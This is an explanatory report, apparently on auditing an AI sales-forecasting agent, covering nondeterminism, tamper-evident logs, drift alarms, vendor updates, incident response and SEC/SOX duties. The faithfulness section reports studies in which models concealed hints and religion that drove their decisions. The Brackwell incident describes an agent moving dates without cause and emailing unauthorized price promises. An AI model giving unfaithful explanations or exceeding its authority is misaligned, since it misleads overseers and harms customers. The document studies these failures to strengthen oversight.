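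At a temperature of zero, a language model always picks the highest-scoring next token, yet its answers can still vary. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports that a model gave 80 different answers to the same request about the physicist Richard Feynman, sent 1,000 times at temperature zero. The first 102 tokens were always identical, but then 992 answers gave his birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City". The answers differed because computers round numbers, so the order of addition can change the result. For example, a computer calculates (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ as 0 but 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) as 0.1. A server processes many customers' requests together, and the size of the group changes the order in which it adds numbers. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* adds that the number and type of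 processors also matter, most of all for models that reason at length before answering.

Thinking Machines Lab got 1,000 identical answers with modified software, although that software took 42 seconds instead of 26 in a speed test on a smaller model. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) concludes that exact repetition is a solvable engineering problem. But Brackwell rents its model and can't choose the vendor's software. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) found that small numerical differences between runs matter most for tokens with a probability between 0.2 and 0.8, and hardly at all near 0 or 1. Reruns are therefore likely to differ most on close calls, which are also the decisions an auditor is most likely to question.

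An agent's steps vary more than its conclusions. On one of Khatchadourian's tasks, involving faulty data records, Claude Sonnet 4 reached the same decision in all three runs on 84% of cases, but used its tools in the same order on only 26%. In one case it decided in all three runs to quarantine a record with a negative price, but used a tool to alert a person only in the first. A sales agent could likewise choose the same closing date in two runs but write to the customer in only one, so Brackwell has to compare actions as well as results. It also has to compare equal numbers of runs, because full agreement becomes less likely as runs are added. An agent that gives one answer 90% of the time and another 10% of the time has a 73% chance of giving the same answer in all of three runs, but only a 43% chance in all of eight.

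To rerun a decision fairly, Brackwell supplies the stored emails and CRM results instead of current ones. If the agent then requests something it didn't request originally, there is no stored result, and the auditor should record that as a difference.

An auditor can still check much of a decision even when rerunning the agent gives a different result. The auditor can multiply each of the 200 stored values by its probability and add the results, read the manager's email, compare the log with the CRM, and confirm that the analyst had authority to approve. Rerunning the decision 20 times can also show how close it was. An agent that moves the date in 19 of the reruns is interpreting the email consistently, but if it does so in only 11, its choice is close to random.

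### Whether the stated reason is the real one

The log also contains the agent's stated reason for each decision. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and researchers test whether this reasoning is faithful, meaning it reflects what drove the answer. A common method is to plant a hint in the question and see whether the model mentions it. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) cites a 2025 finding that reasoning models mentioned relying on such hints less than 20% of the time.

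In *Biases in the Blind Spot*, Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) studied decisions closer to business by giving seven models pairs of job, loan and university applications that differed in one detail. In one pair, a sentence about the applicant's religion changed Claude Sonnet 4's decision on a loan. The model cited the same debt-to-income ratio in both explanations, once as a fatal problem and once as a weakness that good credit outweighed. Across 2,500 applications, it approved members of minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often, and it gave religion as a reason in only 12.4% of the responses where the decision changed. When the researchers reported no hidden influence, it was usually because the model had openly cited the factor.

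Researchers disagree about how much such an omission proves. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) describes work suggesting that a missing hint may only mean the written reasoning is incomplete. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) notes that reasoning tends to be faithful when the model needs it to solve the problem, but that models often keep reasoning long after settling on an answer. Reading an email and choosing a date is easy for a current model, so its written reasoning may be the less reliable kind that continues after the answer is settled. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) warns that persuasive reasoning can lead people to trust it more than they should.

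Brackwell should treat the agent's reason as a claim to check. COSO likewise describes AI output in general as assertions that need evidence. If the agent writes "buyer postponed to the new budget year", the auditor first checks that the email exists, that it says this, and that the CRM change matches. For most decisions that is enough, because the email justifies the new date regardless of why the model changed it.

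A further test shows whether the stated reason mattered. *Position* (2026) describes changing the factor that a model called decisive and checking whether the answer changes as the reasoning implies. Brackwell could run the agent 20 times on the original email and 20 times on a copy without the sentence about the budget year. If the agent moves the date just as often without the sentence, something else drove the decision. Brackwell could also test whether the decision changes with things that shouldn't matter, such as the seller's name or the gap between revenue and the commit.

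In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) automated this kind of test. In one example, a model misdescribed a piece of code in 26 of 30 attempts, but in only one of 30 after the researchers renamed two misleading labels. A full investigation cost $1 to $2 in model fees. The researchers still expect many of their explanations to be partly wrong, even when such experiments support them. They also tried three tools that read a model's internal activity, but none improved predictions of which edits would change its behavior. For now, editing the input is the better test, and Brackwell can afford to use it on every disputed discount.

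### Attributions in scoring models

Older scoring models are easier to explain. In logistic regression, the score is a sum. For example, a deal might start at −1.10, lose 0.50 because it has been open for over 90 days, and gain 0.30 because the buyer is an existing customer. The total, s, is −1.30, and the win probability is 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−s)), or about 21%. Anyone can repeat the calculation and see what each fact contributed.

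Models built from many decision trees have no such simple sum, so analysts often use SHAP. It adds the inputs in every possible order and averages each input's effect across those orders, just as averaging two orders gave $315,000 for Tuesday's instruction. Ren and colleagues report that SHAP results didn't match language models' own accounts of which inputs had mattered in financial classification tasks.

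An attribution of this kind describes the model rather than the customer, so a low score for an old deal doesn't show that closing it sooner would have helped. If old deals nearly always have few emails too, the method still has to divide the credit between age and email count, and the division may mean little. The calculation also doesn't show whether the seller entered the right opening date. The auditor still has to check the data, but can trust that the arithmetic shown is what the model used.

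### Protecting the log and deleting personal data

Brackwell's agent can't edit its logs, so the CRM and the software that passes requests to the model write the entries. To make later edits visible, Brackwell can use a hash, a short code calculated from a text that changes if anyone alters the text. *aiAuthZ* (2026) describes a log in which each entry's hash depends on the one before:

hashₙ = H(hashₙ₋₁, n, contents of entry n)

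If someone changes the 14:05 entry, its hash no longer matches, and neither does the link to the next entry. A person with full control of the database could recalculate the whole chain, so Brackwell should send the latest hash each day to a place its staff can't alter, such as the auditor's system. Khatchadourian points out that a hash can't recover the original entry, so Brackwell also needs a protected copy.

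Existing rules give only rough guidance on how long to keep the log. Ren and colleagues cite an American rule requiring securities brokers to keep electronic records either in storage that nobody can overwrite or with an audit trail that allows altered records to be recreated. The EU's AI Act requires logs from high-risk systems to be kept for at least six months. Neither rule is aimed at a software company's sales forecast, and none of the supervisory texts Ren and colleagues reviewed prescribes a record format for agents. Six months would be too short for Brackwell, which needs about eight quarters of results to measure the forecast's bias if deals are slightly correlated. It seems sensible to keep figures, versions and approvals for as long as the accounts they support, and call recordings for much less time.

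Recorded calls contain names, voices and sometimes remarks about a buyer's health or colleagues. Deleting a recording would normally break the chain of hashes. *aiAuthZ* avoids this by encrypting the sensitive content, storing it separately and calculating the chain from hashes of that content. Brackwell can then erase the recording while the entry and the decision remain verifiable, but an auditor can no longer check what the buyer said. Before erasing a call that led to a discount, someone should write down the relevant point without personal details, and a second person should confirm it against the recording. Hashes of short items such as phone numbers also need care, because anyone can hash every possible number and find the match.

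### When a vendor runs the model

COSO warns that buying AI from a vendor limits a company's view of training data, model updates and the vendor's own controls. Brackwell may also be unable to see what the vendor adds to Brackwell's instructions. *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) notes that providers may change a model without changing its name, and that OpenAI has offered a "fingerprint" field to help customers notice such changes. A vendor's documentation can also be wrong. Ren and colleagues cite tests in which the knowledge of 2026 models ended three to six months earlier than their vendors stated.

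Brackwell can record everything it sends and receives, including version names and fingerprints, without the vendor's help. It should ask in the contract for notice of changes, access to the vendor's logs after an incident, and continued access to old versions for an agreed period, because nobody can rerun a decision on a model the vendor has withdrawn. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) supports such requests. It says an agent's developers should build logs that capture inputs, tool use, outputs and reasoning, and the companies that deploy the agent should configure the logs and protect them from tampering. An outside assurance report on the vendor can cover some of what remains hidden, but it won't explain a particular decision.

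### Testing the audit trail

Once a quarter, Brackwell can ask an accountant who has never worked with the agent to reconstruct 30 random decisions, with 15 minutes for each. Using only the records and without help from sales, the accountant has to establish what the agent knew, which model and instructions it used, what it did, who allowed it and how the forecast changed. This takes about a day. If all 30 succeed, probably fewer than 10% of all decisions are impossible to reconstruct.

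The sample should come from the CRM's change history, because a sample from the agent's log cannot reveal changes missing from that log. The accountant should also reconstruct the quarter's five largest daily movements in the forecast, since a random sample will probably miss them and the board is sure to ask about them.

Brackwell also needs to know whether it could trace a mistake forwards to every decision it affected. Ren and colleagues suggest planting a known fault and measuring whether a reviewer finds both the fault and all the decisions it affected. None of the studies they reviewed had done this. Brackwell could insert a false email into its test database saying that the bottling plant's parent group has frozen all purchases, then let the agent work for a week. The accountant, who sees only a forecast that looks too low, would have to find the email and list every deal the agent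 changed because of it. In a real repair, any affected deal missing from the list would stay wrong, and any deal listed by mistake would lose a correct update.

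## Watching for decline and stopping the system

An accountant can trace a fault through the records only after someone suspects one. Drift is a loss of accuracy over time as data, markets or the model change. It is easy to miss because each day's work looks much like the last. Brackwell therefore needs alarms that go off early but not constantly, and a rehearsed procedure for stopping the agent and working without it.

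### Why a sound model gets worse

The market can change while the records look the same. If a competitor cuts its prices, Brackwell's deals have the same values, stages and buyers as before, but fewer of them close. A new product has no past outcomes for the model to learn from. Brackwell can also cause drift by redefining a stage. Suppose its 25% win rate after a written proposal comes from years when sellers sent proposals only to buyers with a confirmed budget. If the head of sales drops that condition, weaker deals enter the stage and the agent still gives them a 25% chance of closing.

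Sellers may also learn which entries raise a deal's score. Suppose deals with a named finance director close 40% of the time and other deals 15%. Sellers notice that adding a name raises the score, so they look up names online and add them to 40 more deals worth $100,000 each. The forecast rises by 40 × $100,000 × 0.25 = $1.0 million, although no buyer is more interested than before.

The remedy depends on the cause. If the market has changed, retraining helps, but Brackwell must first wait months for new outcomes. If the vendor has changed the model, returning to the previous version (a rollback) is much faster, as long as the vendor still offers it.

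### Updates from the vendor

Business software vendors often replace the model inside a customer's agent. In April 2026, Moveworks' *Model Update* (2026) announced that the company had already moved customers' agents from GPT-4o to GPT-4.1 and that customers didn't need to do anything. Automation Anywhere changed its default model on June 1, 2026 for every customer who didn't opt out. Microsoft automatically upgrades agents in Copilot Studio but lets customers keep using the retired model for 30 days.

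Thirty days may not be enough to replace a model. *Swapping AI models is easier said than done* (Marshall, 2026) reports an October survey of people who work on AI at companies with at least 100 employees. Among those whose company had replaced a model in a working application, 70% said it took at least a few weeks of extra engineering, and 36% said it took more than a month. In 45% of cases, the company either reworked the application after performance fell or went back to the old model. Ben Kus, chief technology officer of the software firm Box, told Marshall that engineers tailor their software to one model and then "a new model just maybe acts differently".

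Some model changes come without notice. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) describes more than four months of hourly checks on 189 endpoints (an endpoint is one model as served by one provider). The checks flagged 37 suspected changes on 29 endpoints, or very roughly one change per endpoint every two years. The providers didn't confirm them, and 34 of the 37 involved models with downloadable weights, so the rate may be lower for a closed model like the one Brackwell rents.

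*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) describes a cheaper test that needs only the model's answers. It uses inputs on which the model is almost evenly split between two answers, because even a tiny change to the model can shift the split. Brackwell could do something similar by choosing 20 old emails on which the agent moves the closing date in about half of its runs, then running the agent on them every night. If the agent suddenly moves the date almost always or almost never, something has changed, though not necessarily for the worse.

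### Two well-documented incidents

Anthropic has published detailed accounts of two periods when its products got worse. *A postmortem of three recent issues* covers August and September 2025, and *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* covers March and April 2026.

| What went wrong | Began | Anthropic's fix |
|---|---|---|
| Some requests went to the wrong servers | August 5, 2025 | September 4, with the rollout to its own platforms complete by September 16 |
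| Servers sometimes produced stray characters and errors in code | August 25, 2025 | September 2 |
| A fault in choosing the next word | August 25–26, 2025 | September 4–12, depending on the model |
| A lower default level of reasoning | March 4, 2026 | April 7 |
| A bug that kept deleting the model's earlier reasoning | March 26, 2026 | April 10 |
| An instruction to write shorter answers | April 16, 2026 | April 20 |

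In 2025 the server error at first affected 0.8% of requests to the Claude Sonnet 4 model. After a routine change to how Anthropic distributed traffic, it affected 16% in the worst hour, on August 31. Users had reported problems since early August, but Anthropic could not at first distinguish these reports from the usual complaints. Its tests missed the decline, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. The three faults also overlapped, so different customers saw different symptoms.

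Willison's *Claude Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 degraded quality* quotes an early notice that described a 56.5-hour fault in Claude Opus 4.1. A company using Sonnet 4 would have found nothing about its model in that notice. Customers should therefore check their agent's work over a longer period than the vendor first reports, and check again when the vendor publishes more.

The 2026 faults were in Claude Code and two related products, including a kit for building agents. Companies that sent requests directly to the model were unaffected. The model's name stayed the same, so a log of model names would have shown no change. The instruction to write shorter answers passed several weeks of internal testing, but one test in a broader set that Anthropic ran later showed a 3% drop.

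### Testing the two-period rule

Brackwell's own alarm could use forecast error. In an example from COSO, a company retrains its forecasting model or rolls it back when the error exceeds a tolerance for two consecutive periods. Suppose Brackwell sets the tolerance at $0.8 million a quarter. Luck alone takes a sound model past that in about 20% of quarters. A model that overstates every win probability by five points exceeds it in a little over 60%. With the round figures of 20% and 60%, and quarters that are independent of each other:

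| Alarm goes off after | Sound model: average time to a false alarm | Broken model: caught at the first opportunity | Broken model: average time to an alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| One breach | 5 quarters | 60%, after one quarter | 1.7 quarters |
| Two breaches in a row | 30 quarters | 0.6 × 0.6 = 36%, after two quarters | 4.4 quarters |

A sound model has only a 0.2 × 0.2 = 4% chance of breaching in both of two given consecutive quarters, so the rule rarely flags one. The 4% is probably too low, because a recession could make a sound model breach twice in a row. The rule takes more than a year on average to flag a broken model, and about 35% of broken models would go four quarters without triggering it. If Brackwell budgets on the inflated forecast, each of those quarters costs it about $280,000 more than ordinary forecast errors would.

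COSO doesn't specify how long a period is, but a single week is too short to tell a sound model from the one that is five points too high, because about 15 of Brackwell's deals reach an outcome each week. If the alarm counted a breach whenever Brackwell won fewer than two or more than five of them, both models would breach in 23% of weeks. It seems best to keep the quarterly check, start an investigation after one breach and treat two in a row as grounds for replacing the model. For a faster warning, Brackwell needs either a method that adds up evidence from week to week or a different signal.

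### Signals that arrive sooner

Franck, Driscoll and colleagues (2025), in *Monitoring the calibration of probability forecasts with an application to concept drift*, propose a running score that adds up such evidence. After each outcome,

new score = the larger of 0 and (old score + ln(chance of this outcome if the model is wrong ÷ chance if it is right))

Here "wrong" means a specific error that the company wants to catch, such as true odds of winning that are half the stated odds. A stated 25% chance is odds of 1 to 3, and halving those odds gives 1 to 6, or about 14%. Each lost deal then adds ln(0.857 ÷ 0.75) = 0.13 to the score, and each win subtracts 0.56. The score keeps falling back to zero if there are three losses for every win, as the model predicts, but climbs until it crosses a limit if there are six.

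In simulations, Franck and colleagues detected a halving of the odds after 38 outcomes on average, with a false alarm about every 230 outcomes. For Brackwell, that would mean a warning after two and a half weeks on average and a false alarm about every 15 weeks. Brackwell would wait longer, however, because the simulated probabilities ranged evenly from 0 to 100% and an error of five points is smaller than a halving of the odds. Sellers also tend to leave dead deals open, which delays the evidence of losses. Brackwell can get some evidence earlier by keeping a separate score for each stage and counting a move to the next stage as an outcome.

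Four signals together cover most of the causes of drift:

| Signal | Earliest warning | Fault it may reveal | Innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calibration by stage | A few weeks | Win probabilities too high or too low | A run of bad luck |
| Closing dates changed without a message from the customer | The same week | Misread emails or invented reasons | Phone calls that nobody recorded |
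| Share of the agent's decisions that reviewers override | The same week | Any fault that a reviewer can see | A new and stricter reviewer |
| Deals marked as won with no matching invoice | About a month | Wrong stages, wrong values or duplicate deals | Late invoicing |

Unexplained date changes are an especially useful warning sign because they don't depend on whether a deal closes. If the average is ten a week and they occur independently, an alarm set at 20 would go off by chance about once in 290 weeks. If a bad update raised the average to 25, the alarm would have an 87% chance of going off in the first week. Override rates are harder to interpret, since a fall may only mean that reviewers have stopped checking. Invoices arrive late, but the agent can't write to the billing system, so invoices are the best independent check on the CRM.

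Software for monitoring models often includes a different alarm, the population stability index (PSI), which compares recent records with older ones. It sorts the values into bands, often ten, and adds up (new share − old share) × ln(new share ÷ old share) across them. The usual alert threshold is 0.2. *When Drift Detectors Cry Wolf* (Singh, 2026) tested PSI on random daily samples from unchanged census data, so every alarm was false. With 50 records a day, PSI gave an alarm on all 30 days, and with 200 it gave one on 1.6 days on average. With ten bands and 50 records, chance alone produces an average PSI of about 9 ÷ 50 = 0.18. Brackwell shouldn't use PSI on a week's 15 closed deals. Even on all 200 open deals, it would miss a competitor's price cut, because the deals themselves would look the same.

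Frequent checks also produce false alarms. A test with a 5% false alarm rate, run on 250 working days, gives 12 or 13 a year. Farran (2026), in *When Your Model Stops Working*, limits the chance of a false alarm over the monitor's whole life. The method works like a gambler who starts with $1 and bets, at fair odds, that the model's calibration has changed. If it hasn't, the gambler has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching $20, so the alarm goes off at $20. The monitor reacts only to change, so it wouldn't detect a model that was always five points too high. Farran also tested it with 2,500 outcomes before the change and 2,500 after, and Brackwell would need more than three years of deals to supply either set.

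### A bad update at Brackwell

On a Monday in week five, the vendor replaces the model behind Brackwell's agent and tells its customers that no action is needed. The new model starts changing closing dates without any message from the customer, moving quiet deals into the next quarter and bringing active ones forward. By Wednesday afternoon it has moved 13 deals out of the quarter and nine in. Most of the changes cancel out, so the forecast has fallen by only $100,000, and neither the $250,000 limit on net changes nor the quarterly tolerance would reveal the problem. The alarm goes off at 15:00, when the count of unexplained date changes reaches 20.

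| When | Step | What Brackwell does |
|---|---|---|
| Wednesday 15:10 | Suspend actions | Blocks the agent from changing records or sending email, and routes customers' messages to sellers |
| Wednesday 15:30 | Preserve evidence | Copies the CRM, the logs, the agent's notes and settings, and any unsent emails |
| Wednesday 17:00 | Switch to the manual forecast | Multiplies deal values by past win rates for each stage, using Friday night's copy of the CRM |
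| Thursday | Reverse changed records | Has sellers check all 22 changes; they restore 16 dates and keep six |
| Thursday | Notify | Sends the corrected figure to everyone who received the agent's forecast that week |
| Friday to Tuesday | Find the cause | Runs the week's stored emails through the old and new models |
| The next two weeks | Retest and restart | Repeats the full set of tests and gives authority back in steps |

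Suspension comes before diagnosis because the agent can do more damage while people argue about the cause. The vendor may not know the cause either. When OpenAI's *6.1 Sol Degraded Model Performance* (2026) alerted customers to a possible fault on October 27, its first update gave no explanation. Stopping the agent also adds little work at Brackwell, where a person could make its 40 weekly stage changes in about two hours. The system owner, the employee with authority over the agent, should be able to stop it without asking the head of sales.

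Staff have to copy the evidence before they repair anything, because each repair overwrites a record that might explain the fault. Brackwell also keeps the manual forecasting spreadsheet ready and has an analyst produce a forecast with it once a quarter, since nobody will remember how it works after a year without practice. When the analyst sends out the manual figure on Wednesday, they include a one-line warning to finance and the head of sales not to use the agent's figure. The full explanation can wait until Brackwell has corrected the records.

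The software replaces each wrong date with the original from the log. If somebody has edited the deal since, it asks a person first. Restoring the whole CRM from Friday's copy would be quicker than checking 22 changes, but it would erase three days of sellers' work. Brackwell also marks the wrong entries so that they don't train the next model. Training on bad data did lasting harm at Unity. The list of people to notify comes from a record of who opened or received the forecast. It includes two sellers who had cancelled calls to three buyers because the agent had postponed those buyers' deals. If the forecast figure has already reached investors, correcting it is also a legal question.

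### What Brackwell cannot take back

The agent also wrote to four of the buyers whose deals it had postponed and promised to hold their current price until the new date. The discount cap works in the quoting software, so it did not stop promises made by email. Brackwell had planned to raise its prices by 5%, so keeping all four promises could cost up to $20,000 (4 × $5,000).

Brackwell can restore a date in the CRM, but it can't take back an email that a customer has read. By the time it sends a correction, the customer may already have told a finance director what the purchase will cost. Nor can it simply undo a signed discount, a confidential price sent to the wrong buyer, or the loss of a customer who went elsewhere because nobody called. Sellers should phone these customers on Wednesday, before anyone starts on the 22 dates, because a promise gets harder to withdraw as people act on it.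 A lawyer can say whether a promise is binding, but even if it isn't, keeping it for $5,000 is probably wiser than beginning a $100,000 sale by breaking it.

### Finding the cause and restarting

When Brackwell runs the stored emails through both models, only the new one moves dates without a reason. That points to the update, but the agent's instructions may have contributed. Anthropic found its faulty instruction by removing lines one at a time and measuring the effect of each. Brackwell does the same and traces the problem to the line "keep closing dates realistic". The old model applied it only when a customer mentioned timing, but the new one applies it to every deal. Brackwell rewrites the line so that the agent needs a message or a recorded call to move a date.

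COSO describes a company that returns a retrained model to use only after people have tested it alongside the previous version and the control owner and reviewers have signed off. Brackwell repeats its usual test tasks on both models and adds new ones based on this failure. It also records the cause, the repair and the test results in an incident log. Meanwhile, it can use the old model, which the vendor keeps available for 30 days.

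After the tests, the new model handles two sellers' deals for a week while the old one handles the rest. Anthropic now promises a similar gradual release for its own riskier changes. The new model then takes over all the deals, but under Brackwell's usual rule for a new model, a person must approve every date change for about eight weeks. The old model will become unavailable before those eight weeks end, so if the new one fails again in week ten, Brackwell will have to go back to the manual forecast.

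## Using an AI forecast in accounts and statements to investors

Brackwell can easily withdraw a bad forecast from its own managers, but not from shareholders, some of whom may already have bought or sold shares because of it. If Brackwell's shares trade on an American stock exchange, its chief executive and finance chief are personally responsible for much of what the company reports, and the agent's forecast becomes part of the evidence behind statements they sign. The rules that apply depend on how the forecast reaches investors.

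### Three routes from the pipeline to investors

An AI sales forecast reaches investors most directly through revenue guidance, the company's public statement of the revenue it expects, usually included in the press release with its quarterly results. The forecast can inform estimates in the accounts that depend on future sales. It can also shape management's commentary in the quarterly and annual reports, which must describe known trends that are reasonably likely to have a material effect on revenue.

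Two sets of controls apply. Internal control over financial reporting (ICFR) is meant to keep a company's accounts reliable. Disclosure controls are broader and are meant to ensure that everything the company must report reaches management and is disclosed on time.

| Route | What Brackwell might publish | Under ICFR? | Under disclosure controls? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue guidance | Expected revenue of $5.0 million next quarter | No | Usually, by the company's own choice |
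| Accounting estimates | The value of a business it bought | Yes | Yes |
| Management commentary | Why orders are slowing | No | Yes |

Disclosure controls do not clearly cover guidance, because their legal definition includes only information that a company must report, and no rule requires a company to publish guidance. It still makes sense for Brackwell to check guidance as carefully as the information it must report, since guidance is often the first number investors look at.

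Accounting estimates can magnify a forecasting error. Suppose Brackwell once bought a competitor, and its accounts now show the combined business at $24 million. Of this, $6 million is goodwill, the part of the purchase price that exceeded the value of the competitor's identifiable assets. Each year Brackwell must carry out an impairment test, which checks whether the business is still worth the amount in the accounts. With a correct forecast of $5.0 million a quarter, annual revenue is $20 million and the 40% margin is $8.0 million. After fixed costs of $6.0 million, Brackwell has $2.0 million left. At a discount rate of 10%, and ignoring growth and tax, the business is worth

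$2.0 million ÷ 0.10 = $20 million

so Brackwell must write off $4 million of goodwill. If the model overstates every win probability by five percentage points, forecast revenue is $24 million a year, $3.6 million is left and the business appears to be worth $36 million. Brackwell then writes off nothing. Revenue is 20% too high but the value is 80% too high, because the fixed costs stay the same.

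Internal control over financial reporting (ICFR) has to cover the data behind an accounting estimate, including deal stages in the CRM that an agent may have changed. COSO describes a company that let generative AI record expected expenses based on the pattern of past invoices. When one supplier switched from monthly to quarterly bills, the system missed the monthly expense, which contributed to a correction the following month.

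Uses like these are spreading. *AI Moves Into High-Stakes Financial Judgments, Raising the Bar for Governance* (O'Bannon, 2026) reports that AI now contributes to the estimates and judgments that external auditors review. An earlier article, *1 in 4 Execs Admit Financial Reporting AI Errors* (O'Bannon, 2026), reports that a quarter of executives admitted that AI errors in financial reporting had reached people outside the company. That figure doesn't show how large the errors were or whether they changed anyone's reported profit.

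### What the chief executive and finance chief certify

The certifications come from the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which Congress passed after a series of accounting scandals. The Center for Audit Quality's *ICFR's Role in the Public Company Accountability Framework* describes the act as a system in which the duties of management, boards, audit committees, auditors and regulators reinforce one another.

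Under section 302, the two executives each sign a statement with every quarterly and annual report. They state that they have reviewed the report, that to their knowledge it contains no material falsehood or misleading omission, and that the accounts fairly present the company's finances. They accept responsibility for ICFR and disclosure controls, and confirm that they have evaluated the disclosure controls. They also confirm they have told the auditors and the audit committee about significant weaknesses in ICFR, and about any fraud by people with an important role in it.

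Section 906 requires a second certification, which carries criminal penalties. An executive who signs it knowing that the report doesn't meet the requirements faces a fine of up to $1 million and up to ten years in prison. For a wilful false certification, the limits are $5 million and 20 years. Neither certification covers guidance in a press release, although a false press release can still break securities fraud laws.

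Section 404 requires management to assess ICFR once a year. Larger companies also need an auditor's opinion on ICFR, but under the rules in force since 2020, a company with Brackwell's revenue does not need one as long as the public holds less than $700 million of its shares. *Like a Sentinel Standing Watch, the Financial Statement Auditor Is Indispensable*, from the PCAOB, the American regulator of auditors, explains that the auditor's opinion concerns the controls as of the year-end. Management's assessment has the same date. If the vendor replaces Brackwell's model on December 10, eleven months of tests on the old model are therefore poor evidence for the assessment.

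Management can't call its internal control over financial reporting (ICFR) effective if it finds a material weakness, which means a reasonable possibility that a material error would get past the controls. Deloitte's *3.6 Internal Control Over Financial Reporting* quotes regulatory guidance that several lesser faults can together amount to a material weakness if they affect the same figure. At Brackwell, the limit on stage changes, the human reviewers and the finance analyst are all checks on the same forecast. A small fault in each might not worry anyone until an accountant considers them together at year-end.

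### COSO's controls for forecasts

Most American companies assess their ICFR against a framework that COSO published in 2013. COSO's February 2026 guidance applies that framework to generative AI and sorts uses of AI into eight types by what the system does. The agent's forecast falls under "judgment, forecasting, and insight generation", but its changes to deal records fall under another type, which covers agents that carry out tasks with little human input. Brackwell needs the controls for both types because the forecast depends on the records.

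For forecasts, COSO names four main risks: invented content, old or incomplete sources, reviewers who rely too much on the output, and predictions without a sound basis. Its main controls are:

- A qualified reviewer approves every material forecast, under written rules on who signs off at what level.
- The forecast cites its sources, and the record includes the views of reviewers who disagreed.
- Staff test how far the result depends on its main assumptions, and compare it with a rival model.
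- Staff compare forecasts with results, investigate large differences, and arrange independent reviews.

Brackwell already does much of this, but it would have to add the record of disagreement. That record is valuable for an impairment test because one optimistic assumption can remove a write-off. In COSO's example, a finance team's cash-flow model used outdated payment terms from an old customer contract. The team then made every model take payment terms from a verified repository of current contracts. In another example, an AI writing assistant put unpublished forecasts into a draft shareholder letter, and the company blocked it from inserting any unpublished figure that the investor relations team had not approved.

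COSO suggests mean absolute percentage error as one metric for forecasts, but that measure favours low forecasts, as Gneiting's simulation showed. Brackwell should report bias in dollars alongside it.

COSO also gives a working definition of reliance. Management relies on AI when it depends on the system's output as part of its evidence that an ICFR control is well designed or works. Suppose the control is a review of the sales forecast used in the impairment test:

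| | What happens at Brackwell | Evidence Brackwell must keep |
|---|---|---|
| Reliance | The agent compares its forecast with past results and reports that it is reasonable. The finance chief approves it after reading only that report. | The instructions, settings and model version, the reasons for the sample tested, how staff resolved exceptions, and enough records to show that the control worked |
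| Non-reliance | The agent makes the same comparison, but an analyst repeats it from invoices and signed contracts, and records the review and approval. | Proportionately less about the AI |

An analyst can rely on an AI agent's work without realizing it, even when checking its forecast. If the analyst repeats the calculation from CRM stages that the agent changed, the two totals will agree even when the stages are wrong. The analyst needs some evidence that the agent can't edit, such as invoices, contracts and customers' own emails.

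The American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA) and Financial Executives International, an association of finance chiefs, are two of COSO's five sponsors, so the guidance has the backing of people who audit accounts and people who prepare them. But it is voluntary, and COSO warns that it is general information and may differ from regulators' views.

### What the SEC's staff expects

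The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American listed companies, has so far given advice on AI in financial reporting instead of new rules. On June 4, 2026, Michal Dusza, a deputy chief accountant at the SEC, said that the technology was changing too fast for prescriptive guidance and suggested that a set of reminders might follow within months (Ho, 2026, *SEC Staff Eye AI Reminders, Not Prescriptive Rules, for Financial Reporting*). In the meantime, he pointed companies to frameworks such as COSO's and to the SEC's existing guidance on internal control over financial reporting.

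Dusza raised three concerns. Management may not know which AI systems its suppliers use, or what assurance it can get about them. Companies may lack controls over the huge amounts of data that AI systems consume. And because almost any employee can now build a tool with AI, an annual risk assessment may miss one that has since begun to affect the accounts. At Brackwell, a salesperson could set up an agent that edits closing dates, and the finance department might not learn of it until the impairment test.

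The reminders seem to have come on December 3, when the SEC's chief accountant, Kurt Hohl, published *Responsible Use of Super Intelligence in Financial Reporting*. "Super intelligence" is the SEC's current term for AI in general, not for a system that surpasses people. Bramwell (2026) reports in *Trump Says SEC Plans to Mandate Use of ‘Super Intelligence’ Term* that the president said the agency planned to make the term mandatory.

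观点新媒体's *美国SEC警示财报AI风险 管理层责任不得转移技术供应商* (2026), a Chinese news summary, reports that Hohl wrote that management remains responsible for the accounts and internal control, and cannot pass that responsibility to a technology supplier. He accepted that AI can make analysis more efficient and help find unusual transactions, but warned that systems that are opaque, probabilistic, adaptive and able to act by themselves can also introduce errors and fraud. He said companies should manage these systems within their existing control frameworks, and people should check more of a system's work until the company has established that it is reliable. A company may later reduce its real-time checks of individual outputs, but it may not remove human oversight. Hohl described excessive reliance on AI tools as a failure of human accountability.

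This fits Brackwell's practice of relaxing approval gates only after a long run of correct decisions. It also leaves management with the hard question of what would establish reliability, because 观点新媒体 mentions no error rate or number of tests that would be enough.

The different sources don't have the same force:

| Source | Status | Main point for Brackwell |
|---|---|---|
| Sarbanes-Oxley Act and SEC rules | Law | Executives certify reports, and management assesses ICFR |
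| PCAOB auditing standards | Binding on the auditor | The auditor must get enough evidence for its opinion |
| Hohl's statement and Dusza's remarks | Views of SEC staff | Management stays responsible and should check AI more closely until it proves reliable |
| COSO's 2013 framework | Private, but accepted by the SEC for assessing ICFR | Gives the standard for judging controls |
| COSO's 2026 guidance | Private and voluntary | Suggests controls and defines reliance |

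The chief accountant is the SEC's principal adviser on accounting and auditing, according to CLS Blue Sky Blog's *SEC’s Chief Accountant Speaks on SEC and PCAOB Developments* (2025). He can't make rules alone, and a company doesn't break the law merely by departing from his advice. But it would be in a weak position if a reporting error followed from something he had warned about. The SEC is also assembling a team of lawyers and accountants to find cases where aggressive judgment becomes misleading disclosure, according to Chambers (2026), in *SEC has a new accounting enforcement unit. What should you do?*. The team might examine, for example, a sales forecast that removes a $4 million write-off.

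### What a vendor's assurance report leaves out

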